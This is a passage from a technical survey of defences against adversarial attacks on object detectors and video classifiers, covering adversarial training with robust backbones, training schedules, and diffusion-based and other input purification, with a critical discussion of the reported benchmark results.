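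All of these methods except RobustDet lowered SSD's clean mAP by at least 20 points, and RobustDet did not protect SSD. As of 2022, adversarial training worked on detectors to the extent that it gave some protection, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy.

### Starting from a robust classifier

Earlier defences took a backbone pretrained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and introduced attacks only when fine-tuning the detector on a smaller set of images with boxes. Li and colleagues argued that this was too late, because an ordinary backbone starts out fragile and adversarial training needs more data than detection sets provide. Their recipe leaves the detector's architecture alone:

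1. Start from a backbone that was itself adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier.
2. Fine-tune the whole detector with adversarial training, but give the backbone a tenth of the usual learning rate, so that it changes slowly.

They also switched to an optimiser called AdamW, which modern detectors commonly use.

Adversarial pretraining takes three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but public models are available. For the second stage, Li and colleagues used free adversarial training. Ordinary PGD training makes several passes through the network to compute the attack before each model update. The free version updates the model and the perturbation together on every pass, and uses each batch of images four times in a row. Training with a full ten-step PGD attack took roughly ten times as long and achieved nearly the same result on Faster R-CNN (32.4 mAP under the classification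 attack, against 32.2 for free training).

With the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN gained 11 points on clean images, 13 under the classification attack and about 12 under each of the other two attacks, compared with the same training on an ordinary backbone. SSD, which takes smaller images, gained 3 to 7 points on each measure. When Li and colleagues extended adversarial training on an ordinary backbone to ten times its length, robustness still levelled off well below that of the new recipe.

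How the fine-tuning is done matters almost as much as where it starts. These are the results for Faster R-CNN with AdamW, again on VOC:

| Backbone at the start | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from a detector trained on clean images | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

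At the full learning rate, the robust backbone had almost no advantage left, even though every fine-tuning image was attacked. Freezing the backbone preserved most of the benefit. The optimiser also matters, since the full learning rate still gave 29.0 under attack with the older SGD optimiser. Fine-tuning can therefore erase robustness acquired in classification, and a developer who swaps in a robust backbone without adjusting the training may see little improvement.

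### Results by detector and attack

Li and colleagues then trained three kinds of detector on COCO: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a relative of DETR that trains faster. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with a budget of 4/255. All the models in the table were adversarially trained on COCO and differ only in the detector and the backbone they started from. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer one of similar size.

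| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | ordinary ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| FCOS | robust ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
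| FCOS | robust ConvNeXt-T | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | robust ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| DN-DETR | robust ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

Without adversarial training, the ResNet-50 versions score 61 to 62 on clean images and at most 1.4 under the classification attack. The transformer-based DN-DETR is also vulnerable, scoring 0.2 under that attack. A robust ResNet-50 improves every figure in the table, although DN-DETR gains almost nothing under the localisation attack.

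Clean scores rise too, so part of the improvement under attack comes from the detectors being more accurate overall. A fairer comparison is the share of its clean score that each detector keeps. Under the classification attack, the three detectors keep 41–50% with an ordinary backbone, 52–56% with a robust ResNet-50 and 58–62% with a robust ConvNeXt-T. A robust backbone therefore improves robustness as well as accuracy, but the raw scores overstate the gain in robustness.

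ConvNeXt-T differs from ResNet-50 in design as well as in robustness, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Li and colleagues came closer with another comparison, which held the architecture and the detection training fixed. They took two versions of ConvNeXt-T that other researchers had adversarially trained in different ways, with 44.4% and 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The more robust version produced the better detector in all three cases, with gains of 2.2 to 3.1 points under the classification attack.

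Large objects were better protected than small ones. On the stricter COCO score, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 fell under attack from 40.7 to 22.2 on large objects, keeping 55% of its score, and from 15.0 to 5.6 on small ones, keeping 37%. The other two detectors showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows clean accuracy at that size, which is true of the ranking but understates the proportionally larger loss on small objects. Most of the errors the attacks caused were missed objects and background mistaken for objects, which a classifier trained to name one object per picture never had to avoid.

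These numbers probably overstate robustness a little. Li and colleagues did not run the stronger AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and some of its component attacks work only on classifiers. They also did not test attacks on NMS or patch attacks, which call for different training. But their detectors have no discriminator or purifier that could hide the gradients, and each attack used the full model's gradient.

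### Why the backbone matters so much

With the same robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors scored within 2.5 points of each other under the classification attack, despite their very different designs. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T added 4 to 7 points. Li and colleagues infer that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts that produce the boxes.

Their explanation is that a small change to the image grows as it passes through the layers of a network. If it grows in the early layers, the later ones receive a large disturbance that training can hardly correct. They checked this on an ImageNet classifier by splitting a ResNet-50 into two halves with about the same number of parameters, and adversarially training one half while freezing the other. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD and 80.6% on clean images, compared with 9.9% and 76.2% for the late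 half. This supports the explanation for classifiers. The explanation is also plausible for detectors, because their box-producing layers come after the backbone.

Among the adversarially trained detectors, perturbations transferred more easily between two detectors with the same backbone than between two with the same detection design, which also suggests that the backbone matters. This pattern does not always hold for ordinary detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* found that attacks transferred well among versions of DETR with different ResNet backbones, but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. The ResNets in that study were closely related, however, which may have made the backbone seem less important.

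Li and colleagues also moved computation from the detection layers to the backbone while keeping the speed about the same. All three detectors improved, by 0.8 to 1.6 points under the classification attack. In a preliminary test, they also applied their recipe to a panoptic segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to an object or a type of background. The model scored 20.6 under attack, compared with 15.9 for an earlier defence that had faced a weaker attack. A robust backbone therefore probably helps with tasks other than bounding-box detection.

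### Ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary corruption

These results seem to conflict with *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022), in which Yamada and Otani fine-tuned adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers for object detection and concluded that the classifiers' robustness did not help. Both research groups took ResNet-50 models from the same public source, a 2020 project by Salman and colleagues, but used them differently.

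Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network in the ordinary way on clean images. They tested their detectors on 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, snow and changes in contrast, rather than on attacks. These corruptions degrade a picture but are not designed to fool a particular model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on attacked images, slowed the changes to the backbone, and tested with PGD attacks.

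| | Yamada and Otani | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | adversarial, ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5 | adversarial |
| Fine-tuning | ordinary | adversarial, with a slow backbone |
| Test | image corruptions | PGD with full access |

Yamada and Otani's figures are also less negative than their conclusion. Averaged across the corruptions, the detector with an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 26.5% of its clean COCO score. Those with adversarially trained versions lost less, and the loss shrank as the pretraining budget grew, from 24.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 21.6% at 1.0, 21.0% at 3.0 and 20.8% at 5.0. On ImageNet, the loss instead grew from 20.7% to 23.6% as the budget increased, which may be why they saw no transfer. However, the models with larger budgets also scored lower on clean images, so losing a smaller share did not necessarily leave them with a higher score on corrupted ones.

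A plain Swin-T, a transformer of about the same size, lost only 18.1% without special training. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from architecture survives fine-tuning because it is not stored in the weights. This fits their comparison of an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that other researchers had trained on heavily altered images to resist corruption. With the backbone frozen, noise lowered the ordinary model's detection score by 36.1% and the specially trained model's by 16.4%. When they fine-tuned everything, the gap across all corruptions was smaller, with the ordinary model losing 26.5% and the specially trained one 21.8%.

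Neither study tested a robust backbone with ordinary fine-tuning against a real attack, although this is the easiest and most tempting option for a developer. According to the survey, Awais and colleagues did consider it and found that a robust backbone alone brings no significant improvement, because ordinary training makes the backbone lose its robustness. Their remedy, FROD, preserves robustness mainly by changing how the network's normalisation layers update. A stronger version adds a loss that keeps the detector's features close to those of the robust backbone, and introduces attacked images late in training. Their results agree with the learning-rate experiment of Li and colleagues, in which even adversarial fine-tuning erased most of the benefit if the backbone changed too quickly.

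### Training on ready-made attacks

The discussion so far assumes that the attack adapts to the model during training. In their 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues instead attacked the VOC2007 training images once, then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the results to learn which published attack produces the best training material. The attacks are too slow to repeat throughout training. OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features, takes 44 seconds per image, so attacking the roughly 5,000 training images again for each of YOLOv3's 50 epochs would take about four months on the graphics card they used.

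Here are the mAP scores of the resulting YOLOv3 models. The EBAD attack, which causes wrong labels, has a budget of 50/255, enough to distort images visibly. The CAA attack, which exploits scene context, uses its ε = 30 setting.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
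| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD | 71.9 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD | 70.8 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 69.5 |

Each model scored higher against the attack it was trained on. The OSFD-trained model scored 69.1 against OSFD and 53.5 against EBAD, while the EBAD-trained model scored 49.4 against OSFD and 66.0 against EBAD. Each was also less robust to the kind of error that its training attack did not emphasise. Under EBAD, the OSFD-trained model lost 24% of its classification success ratio and 14% of its APloc, the score that ignores labels. Under OSFD, the EBAD-trained model lost 17% and 23% respectively.

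The high scores may overstate the retrained models' robustness, because Winter and colleagues apparently did not rebuild the attacked test images against those models. They tested with "the same set of attacks" as in their benchmark and do not report rebuilding the images. The EBAD-trained model scored 68.7 on clean images but 70.0 on images attacked by EBAD at ε = 10, whereas an attacker with access to the model could have kept the score at 68.7 by leaving the images unchanged. Fine-tuning on clean images, which is not a defence, raised the score against that weaker EBAD attack from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between training and test data, but the same rise would be expected if the perturbations were fitted to the old weights. The same fine-tuning hardly weakened OSFD, the attack in the benchmark that carries over best between models.

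If the test images were fixed, the scores measure resistance to known perturbations and are weak evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who targets it. The difference can be large. Zhang and Wang's detector scored about 49 mAP against DAG, an attack that pushes every candidate box towards a wrong label, when they built the attack on other detectors, but 28.5 when they built it on the defended detector itself. Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN kept 32.2 at a budget of 8 under an attack built directly on it, and it is hard to believe that Winter and colleagues' models would keep 66 at a budget of 50 under similar conditions.

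The failures are more reliable evidence than the successes, because a stronger attack could only lower these scores further. Training on EBAD does not protect well against OSFD, even when OSFD has not been adapted to that training. The gap is wider on Faster R-CNN, where the EBAD-trained model scored 64.5 against EBAD and 33.7 against OSFD.

Training on a mix of the two attacks removed most of the weakness. With 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD images, YOLOv3 came within 0.2 points of the OSFD specialist on OSFD and within 1.2 points of the EBAD specialist on EBAD, and lost only 2.8 points on clean images. These results may only reflect that the model had trained on both attacks. CAA is a better test because it was not in the mixture, and the mixed model scored 69.6 against it, almost 3 points above the better specialist. But on Faster R-CNN the same mixture scored 68.8 against CAA, barely above the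 EBAD specialist's 68.6, so the evidence that mixing helps against unfamiliar attacks is weak.

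## Adversarial training of video classifiers

A video classifier returns one label, so adversarial training needs no new loss. The difficulties come from the input. Attacks take longer to compute, the attacker can alter many more pixels, and some attacks depend on time.

### What the extra frames change

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A K-step PGD attack adds about K more of each, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation. The ratio is the same for images, but with video each pass covers a whole clip. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, used clips of 40 colour frames at 112 × 112 pixels. Such a clip contains 1.5 million values, ten times as many as a 224 × 224 colour image. If each value needed the same amount of computation, one such adversarial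 training step on the clip would take as much computation as 110 ordinary steps on the image. Video often needs more computation per value, because many video classifiers are 3D convolutional networks, whose filters also extend over time. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter needs three times as many multiplications per position as a 3 × 3 one.

Most of the research therefore uses small datasets, mainly UCF101 (13,320 clips in 101 action classes) and HMDB-51 (about 7,000 clips in 51 classes). In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), PGD training of a Video Swin Transformer on UCF101 took 372 minutes. Kinetics-700, which developers use for pretraining, has about 68 times as many videos as UCF101's standard training set, so the same training would take about two and a half weeks on the same hardware if the time grew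 in proportion. For this reason, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, consider adversarial training impractical for large video models and purify the input instead.

Having more pixels to perturb does not always make an attack stronger. If a model scores each frame separately and averages the results, perturbing every frame changes the average only about as much as perturbing one image changes that image's score. A model that compares frames may be easier to attack, because small changes in different frames can add up. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of video classifiers, suggests that how a model combines frames matters more for robustness than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. TSN, an older model that averages frame scores, kept 42% of its clean accuracy across the benchmark's attacks, while the more accurate UniFormerV2 kept 31%.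 The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only weakly supports the idea that combining frames differently explains the gap.

Attacks that exploit time, such as flickering and sparse attacks, are a separate problem. A flicker that changes pixels by at most 8 levels lies within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a model that resisted every change within that budget would also resist the flicker. Patches and borders can usually change pixels by any amount, and there is no particular reason to expect PGD training to protect against them.

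### How strong the training attacks should be

Kinfu and Vidal studied adversarial training of video classifiers in 2022 using 3D ResNeXt-101, a 3D convolutional network. They pretrained it on Kinetics-700 and fine-tuned it on UCF101, where it reached 92.3% accuracy. The PGD attack reduced its accuracy to about 2%.

They first looked for the step size that does the most damage. Small steps produced very weak attacks, and steps above the best value also did less damage. Increasing the step size beyond 2ε made no difference, because a step of 2ε already takes any pixel value within the budget to its edge or beyond, and projection clips the excess. The best step size was about 0.2(ε + 1), measured in pixel levels. At a budget of ε = 8, this is 1.8 levels, close to the 2 levels that Li and colleagues chose for detectors.

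Kinfu and Vidal then trained models with different attacks and tested each with PGD at the best step size. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 in percent, with budgets and step sizes in pixel levels.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.65 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| Budget 8, best step (1.8) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.39 |
| Budget 8, half the best step | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.22 |
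| Budget 8, step 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Budget 4, step 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Budget 12, step 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Adaptive | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Curriculum, rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Curriculum, falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.61 | 5.40 |

The model trained on the strongest attacks had 28.8% accuracy on clean videos and between 9.39% and 20.5% under attack. Training with the same budget but a step size of 8, which weakens the attack, raised every figure. Kinfu and Vidal conclude that training on optimal attacks does not produce the best defence. Their results hardly support their other claim, that a smaller training budget gives more robustness. When tested at a budget of 8, the model trained at 4 scored 19.9%, while the model trained at 8 scored 23.3%.

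The model trained on the strongest attacks kept 48% of its clean accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 36% for the model trained with a step of 8. Its scores under attack are therefore low mostly because it recognises actions poorly even without an attack. Training on strong attacks from the start may have prevented it from learning the task.

The other two methods vary the budget during training. Adaptive training draws it from 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 12, with probability

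P(εᵢ) = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ

where Lᵢ is the model's total loss under attacks with budget εᵢ. The model therefore trains more often on the budgets that currently do it the most harm. Curriculum training raises the budget in stages, and it gave the best result at every budget in the table. Reversing the order was much worse. The falling schedule ended on clean videos but reached only 47.8% on them, while the rising schedule ended on attacked videos and reached 61.1% on clean ones. This also suggests that early exposure to strong attacks harms learning. Even with the rising schedule, the gap between training and test accuracy kept growing, which is a sign of overfitting.

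Kinfu and Vidal reported much higher scores, up to 63.8% at ε = 8, after adding a generative network that cleans the clip before classification. But they did not attack that network, so these are gray-box results and not comparable with those in the table.

### Several kinds of attack at once

Lo and Patel tested whether training on one kind of attack protects against others, also using 3D ResNeXt-101 and UCF101. Besides PGD at 4/255, they used three attacks that can set the affected pixels to any value: a 30 × 30 rectangle in each frame, a border 10 pixels wide, and 100 scattered pixels per frame. A model trained on PGD had an accuracy of 49.0% against PGD and 67.1% against scattered pixels, but only 5.0% against rectangles and 0.6% against borders. A model trained on rectangles scored 69.0% against rectangles and 54.0% against borders, but only 12.5% against PGD and 17.6% against scattered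 pixels.

Lo and Patel attribute part of the problem to batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features using their average and spread in the training data. Clean clips and different kinds of attacked clips have different statistics, so one shared estimate fits none of them well. Their method, MultiBN, shares all the convolution weights but gives each normalisation layer three branches: one for clean clips, one for PGD and similar attacks, and one for rectangles and similar attacks. It processes a clip as follows:

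1. A smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, estimates which of the three groups the clip belongs to.
2. A softmax function turns its scores into three weights that add up to 1.
3. Each normalisation layer outputs the weighted sum of its three branches.

MultiBN was trained on clean clips, PGD and rectangles, with borders and scattered pixels held out for testing. It scored 74.2% on clean clips, 44.6% against PGD and 58.6% against rectangles. It scored 44.3% against borders and 53.7% against scattered pixels, compared with 18.5% and 49.6% for a standard model trained on all the losses together. MultiBN therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, though each resembled one it had trained on. It classified only 34.8% of the clips correctly under all five conditions, and only 5.0% on HMDB-51.

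MultiBN, like the detector RobustDet, relies on a component that recognises the attack. When Lo and Patel chose the branches by hand, accuracy under PGD was 46.4% through the right branch and 21.3% through the clean one, so an attacker has a reason to mislead the selector. Lo and Patel tested this by attacking the classifier and selector together, but this reduced accuracy less than attacking the classifier alone. The result is encouraging, although the two goals may have produced conflicting gradients, as the classification and localisation losses do in a detector. The main tests also used only five attack steps. None of the four attacks exploits the order of the frames, and Lo and Patel left temporal information to future work.

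Kinfu and Vidal adaptively trained a model on four attacks: two based on frame saliency, one using patches and one using borders. They then tested it on 100 videos against those attacks and against flickering, an attack that uses time and was absent from training. Accuracy rose from 0–7% to 67.5–80.2% against the four training attacks, but only from 42.3% to 53.1% against flickering.

### Training with one attack step

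The obvious way to save time is to reduce K to 1. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist single-step attacks but remains vulnerable to longer ones. The method of Wang and colleagues, VFAT-WS, tries to prevent this by making the model rely less on fine detail, where they argue that most adversarial noise lies. For each training clip, it does the following:

1. Blur the frames to separate coarse shapes (low spatial frequencies) from fine detail (high ones).
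2. Make a weakly altered clip by moving the detail a few frames along and adding it back to the original shapes. The detail no longer matches the moment shown, so it becomes a less useful clue to the label.
3. Make a strongly altered clip with more blur, a larger shift and detail mixed in from other videos.
4. Attack both clips with a single PGD step.
5. Train the model to label the weakly altered clip correctly with and without the attack, and penalise it if its predictions for either attacked clip differ from its prediction for the weakly altered clip without an attack.

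Wang and colleagues trained two 3D ResNets and a Video Swin Transformer on UCF101 and HMDB-51, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows UCF101 results for two of the models under attacks at 16/255. "Adaptive" is their version of Kinfu and Vidal's method.

| Model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | not given |
| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.5 | 24.5 | 38.2 | 102 |
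| 3D ResNet-18 | Adaptive | 41.1 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 130 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.5 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 40 |
| Video Swin | Ordinary | 59.9 | 2.0 | 7.6 | not given |
| Video Swin | PGD | 40.2 | 22.1 | 39.3 | 372 |
| Video Swin | Adaptive | 42.4 | 20.6 | 36.4 | 411 |
| Video Swin | VFAT-WS | 61.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 115 |

VFAT-WS was about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as PGD training and more accurate on every measure. The paper's headline "nearly 490%" speed-up is relative to OUDefend, an earlier defence that took more than twice as long as PGD training on the same network. The adaptive method had no consistent advantage over plain PGD training.

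The PGD scores are unreliable, because some of them are higher than the clean ones. The PGD-trained Video Swin scored 40.2% on clean UCF101 clips and 43.7% under PGD at 10/255. On HMDB-51 it scored 18.5% and 32.2%. The AutoAttack scores stay below the clean ones and are a better guide, but on the second 3D ResNet, the accuracy of VFAT-WS fell only from 39.2% to 37.6% as the budget rose from 10/255 to 16/255. That looks suspicious, because a larger budget that barely helps the attacker is close to one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

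It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the new form of adversarial training. On 3D ResNet-18, single-step PGD alone scored about 20% under AutoAttack, and the full method scored about 32%. The multi-step baseline did not use the altered clips, which might have improved its score too. On HMDB-51, Video Swin reached 48.0% clean accuracy with VFAT-WS, compared with 18.5% with PGD training, so part of the method's benefit is probably better learning from a small dataset.

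Wang and colleagues also tested nine attack types that were absent from training, including patches, borders and sparse attacks. On UCF101, Video Swin averaged 41.5% with VFAT-WS and 31.9% with PGD training. Some of these scores have the same fault, since all three earlier defences did better against the border attack than on clean clips. The nine attacks did not include flickering, which could be a weak point because it has no fine detail for the model to ignore. In a separate test, a 3D network trained with the weak version of the method was more sensitive to noise confined to the lowest frequencies than one given ordinary training.

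### Video transformers in 2026

*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to VideoMAE V2, a large pretrained video transformer. Its classifier, SpInShield, labels videos of faces as real or fake. During training, a small second network splits the brightness changes in each part of the face into temporal frequencies, then strengthens or weakens each frequency to make the classifier give wrong answers. Training alternates between the two networks.

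Gu and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random fake above a random real video, so guessing scores 50%. SpInShield averaged 88.9% under four fixed distortions of the temporal frequencies. With all other settings the same, a version trained on random distortions of similar strength averaged 78.4%. This is good evidence that adapting the attack to the model during training helps. But when an attacker with full access to the model optimised the distortion for each video, SpInShield's AUC fell to 66.0%.

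Gu and colleagues also tested SpInShield against ordinary PGD, which was absent from training. Its AUC fell from 93.3% on clean videos to 79.2% at 2/255 and 65.0% at 4/255. A leading detector without this training fell from 91.7% to 67.3% and 57.1%. Some protection may carry over to a different kind of attack, but at 4/255, half the usual budget for small images, SpInShield's AUC was closer to chance than to its clean score. Gu and colleagues did not report the same PGD test on a plain VideoMAE V2, so the advantage could come partly from the backbone.

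Adversarial augmentation sounds like adversarial training but can have a different aim. In *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust*, Kim, Gowda and colleagues (2024) trained Video Swin and two other models on videos deliberately altered to be difficult, then tested them on videos from other datasets rather than on attacked videos.

There is still no common test for these methods. VCR-Bench, released in October 2026, includes ten defences that process the input but no adversarial training. Plinskiy and colleagues explain that video results also depend on clip length, which frames the model samples and how it combines predictions from several clips. Two papers can therefore use the same attack and budget and still report scores that can't be compared.

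Another gap is the choice of backbone. Kinfu and Vidal, Lo and Patel, and Gu and colleagues all started from ordinary pretrained weights, although a robust backbone is a large advantage for detectors. Models fine-tuned from ordinary video backbones can inherit their weaknesses. In *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), an attack built on the public VideoMAE model reduced the score of AdaTAD, which locates actions in longer videos using a fine-tuned VideoMAE, from 53.17% to 3.05%. Adversarial pretraining on a large video dataset would test whether a robust backbone also helps video classifiers. At the speed of VFAT-WS, the two and a half weeks estimated for Kinetics-700 would fall to five or six days.

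## Cleaning the input before a video model sees it

Purification avoids the computation needed to attack whole clips during training, but it adds computation when the model is used, because every clip has to pass through the purifier.

### How diffusion removes an attack from an image

DiffPure, the standard diffusion purifier, begins by adding noise to the image:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

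Here x is the attacked image, n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t grows. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and ᾱ_t is 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. That is five times the usual attack budget of 8 levels, so the noise swamps the attack but leaves the main shapes visible. A network trained on clean images then estimates the noise and removes it in small steps.

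*ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved purifier, found that robustness kept rising and clean accuracy kept falling as the number of noising steps grew.

There are two common ways to remove the noise. DDPM removes it one step at a time, adding a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM skips most of the steps and adds no fresh noise. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, DDPM took 101 steps and DDIM took six. DDPM is much slower, but its long, random calculation is harder to attack.

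The randomness in diffusion purifiers may matter more than the cleaning. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against attackers who also know the random noise, and concluded that they resist attacks mainly because they are unpredictable and do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

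### Why cleaning each frame separately works poorly

The simplest way to purify a video is to treat every frame as a separate image. But the noise differs between frames, so the network may restore the same edge or texture slightly differently each time. A classifier that compares frames can mistake those differences for movement. Processing time also grows with the number of frames. *DBLP* (2025), a fast diffusion purifier for images, takes 0.2 seconds per image, so a 32-frame clip would take 6.4 seconds.

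Jiang and colleagues compared two image diffusion models with ModelScope, a video diffusion model. They used 101 clips from UCF101, a budget of 4/255 and the classifier NL, a 3D network with a ResNet-50 backbone. Their adaptive attack was PGD with BPDA, which here treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Diffusion model | Denoising | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Adaptive PGD |
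|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (images) | DDPM | 49.5 | 30.7 | 22.8 |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | DDIM | 63.4 | 49.5 | 35.6 |
| Guided Diffusion (images) | DDPM | 86.1 | 80.2 | 31.7 |
| Guided Diffusion (images) | DDIM | 92.1 | 68.3 | 16.8 |
| ModelScope (video) | DDPM | 94.1 | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| ModelScope (video) | DDIM | 96.0 | 85.1 | 41.6 |

Stable Diffusion with DDPM halved the classifier's accuracy even without an attack. Guided Diffusion preserved the clips much better and did well against the gray-box attack, but under the adaptive attack the classifier was more than twice as accurate with ModelScope. The comparison suggests that a purifier built for images is a poor choice for video, but it does not isolate the effect of processing frames together, because the three models also differ in training data and design.

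### JPEG, shuffled frames and defence patterns

Several video defences take far less computation than diffusion. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Wavelet denoising separates a frame into coarse and fine components and shrinks the fine components that are weak. Temporal shuffling instead reorders the frames.

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that video classifiers rely surprisingly little on motion. When they replaced every frame of a clip with a copy of one frame, four classifiers still recognised 62–69% of the clips they had previously classified correctly. Adversarial perturbations depend much more on frame order, because the attacker fits each frame's perturbation to its position in the clip.

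Their defence builds a new clip from short blocks of consecutive frames, copying each block from a random starting point near its original position. With a range of four frames and a block length of three, frames 10 to 12 of the new clip might be frames 14 to 16 of the old one. The defence repeats this ten times and combines the predictions. Against a repeated gradient attack at 4/255, it raised the I3D classifier's accuracy from 0.3% to 94.1%. The X3D classifier reached only 37.6%, because a perturbation made for one frame of its input also works on nearby frames.

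Hwang and colleagues also tried an attack that averages gradients over many random shuffles (EOT), and I3D kept 97.6% accuracy. That score should have raised doubts, because the ordinary attack left 94.1%, and an attacker who knows about the shuffling can always use that attack instead. Their EOT attack was also weaker with no defence, leaving I3D with 5.5% accuracy, compared with 0.3% under the ordinary attack.

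Jiang and colleagues later ran stronger tests, and the table gives their results for the NL classifier on UCF101 at 4/255. DiffPure uses the ModelScope video model here, so it is already better suited to video than the original DiffPure. The last column shows results when gradients are averaged over 20 random draws.

| Defence | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
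| None | 100 | 8.9 | – | – |
| JPEG | 99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Wavelet denoising | 100 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Temporal shuffling | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| DiffPure with DDIM | 96 | 85.1 | 41.6 | 13.9 |
| DiffPure with DDPM | 94 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 39.6 |

JPEG and wavelet denoising gave no useful protection, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Shuffling the frames worked only against attackers who did not know about it, and not against all of those. TT, a gray-box attack that combines gradients from differently shuffled versions of a clip, reduced accuracy to 12.9% without any knowledge of the defence, because a perturbation that works in many frame orders still works after the frames are shuffled.

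DiffPure with DDPM was the most robust of these, but its accuracy fell from 72.3% under ordinary adaptive PGD to 39.6% when the attacker also averaged over the defence's randomness. An evaluation that stopped at ordinary adaptive PGD would therefore have overstated its robustness.

In 2023, Lee and Ro proposed defence patterns, which overlay a fixed pattern on the frames to obscure the perturbation. Tang and colleagues argue that both shuffling and defence patterns depend on gradient masking, because neither restores the original clip.

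### How VideoPure works

VideoPure, which Jiang and colleagues released in January 2025, builds on ModelScope and needs no training of its own. It processes a clip in five stages:

1. Compress each frame. An encoder turns a 224 × 224 frame into a 28 × 28 grid with four numbers in each cell.
2. Add noise along a fixed path. Instead of drawing random noise, VideoPure uses the noise that the diffusion model predicts. This technique, called DDIM inversion, preserves detail so well that it also preserves the attack. VideoPure therefore predicts the noise for the first frame only and adds the same noise to every frame.
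3. Remove the noise in six steps, and at each step compute an estimate of the finished clean clip.
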